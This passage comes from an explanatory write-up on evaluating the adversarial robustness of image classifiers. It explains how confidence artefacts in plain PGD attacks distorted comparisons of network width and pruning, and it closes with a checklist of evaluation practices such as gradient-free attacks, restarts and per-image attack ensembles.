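Lee and Chandrakasan then compared small convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. Under an ordinary PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1, a network sixteen times as wide as the narrowest one was 10.14 percentage points more accurate. Correcting for excessive confidence and for ReLU and pooling reduced the lead to 0.41 points. Excessive confidence was the main cause of the larger lead. In a separate test of networks trained without weight decay, correcting for confidence alone lowered accuracy by 3.79 points at four times the basic width and by 19.62 points at sixteen times.

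These networks were trained on unaltered images with ordinary weight decay and no adversarial training, so this result doesn't prove that width does nothing for robustness. Such networks have almost no robustness to compare at this budget. One similar network scored 3.82% under plain PGD and 0.03% after the confidence correction. When every network scores close to zero, the scores can't reveal any real benefit of width. The result does show that a higher PGD score doesn't imply that an ordinary network is more robust.

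Lee and Chandrakasan tested a single adversarially trained network, a WRN-28 with a budget of 4/255, and their corrections lowered its accuracy only from 65.58% to 64.82%. Adversarial training keeps presenting a network with difficult images, so the network's margins are probably smaller and its gradients more useful. A correction of 0.8 points cannot explain the gain of roughly five to eight points that wide residual networks get from their first fivefold increase in width. But it is larger than some of the differences that Wu and colleagues measured when they doubled the width again, and those differences changed sign depending on the attack.

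Later comparisons that use AutoAttack are less prone to these faults, partly because one of its attacks uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

Pruning experiments are vulnerable in the same way. Lee and Chandrakasan started with a WRN-28-10 trained on unaltered images and removed a quarter of the remaining weights nine times, with further training after each round, until 7.5% were left. Without weight decay, accuracy under plain PGD fell by more than 25 points, which would suggest that the removed weights had made the network robust. With weight decay, it rose by 3.5 points, which would suggest that pruning improves robustness. Under the corrected attacks, accuracy fell by less than one point without weight decay and rose by less than 0.4 with it, so neither conclusion was justified.

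The direction of the error also varied. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, larger networks often did worse under the plain attacks, and correcting the attacks sometimes widened the gap between small and large networks. Subtracting a fixed amount from the larger network's score therefore won't correct an old comparison.

### Filter findings as evidence

Idle filters do not count against a claim of robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan tested networks trained by Wong and Kolter's method, which had produced very sparse filters on MNIST, and compared the results with mathematical guarantees:

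| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Guaranteed accuracy | Plain PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% |

The true robust accuracy of the MNIST network lies between 75.81% and 77.35%, regardless of how many of its filters are idle. The guarantee comes from a calculation that covers every weight and every permitted perturbation, and only this kind of inspection can replace testing with an attack. The algebra of a threshold filter is a small part of such a proof. It shows that the live filters block an attack of 0.3 on a black pixel, but it doesn't cover grey pixels or the later layers.

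Nor do good filters establish robustness, as the fragile ordinary ImageNet networks and the failed hand-built threshold filters showed.

Findings about filters are most useful when they lead to a specific prediction. A finding that only describes the filters as sparse or diverse is much less useful to a tester. Thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, for example, imply that an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount should succeed, that it should not rely on gradients, and that ℓ∞ accuracy should fall sharply just beyond 0.3. The experiments of Schott and colleagues support all three predictions.

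### Checks to expect behind a robustness claim

A single robust accuracy figure reveals little about how hard anyone tried to lower it. The failures above suggest what a careful evaluation should include:

- The report of results should give the norm, the budget and the clean accuracy, preferably with a curve of accuracy against budget. The curve also provides a test of the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, so no deterministic network can truly score above about 11%, the share of the most common digit. A higher score means that the attack is failing.
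- Gradient attacks should run until extra steps and restarts no longer reduce accuracy. Maini and colleagues found that ten restarts typically lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. One of their networks scored 65.2% in an evaluation with fewer attacks and no restarts, and 58.4% in their full one.
- At least one attack should use no gradients. If it beats the gradient attacks by a wide margin, they are probably being misled. The same suspicion applies if perturbations computed on a different network work better than those computed on the network itself. Lee and Chandrakasan saw this in a network that scored 14.04% under a direct one-step attack and 13.22% under a transferred one.
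- Several attacks should count together, image by image, because different attacks succeed on different images. For the MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms at once, the best single ℓ1 attack left 62.4% accuracy and the combination left 53.9%.
- If a network contains an unusual operation, someone should adapt an attack to it. An adapted attack showed that the runner-up on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was no better than the network it was meant to improve.
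- A comparison of network sizes should use the stronger attacks on every network, including the small ones, as well as matched training data and stopping rules, settings tuned for each size, and several random seeds.
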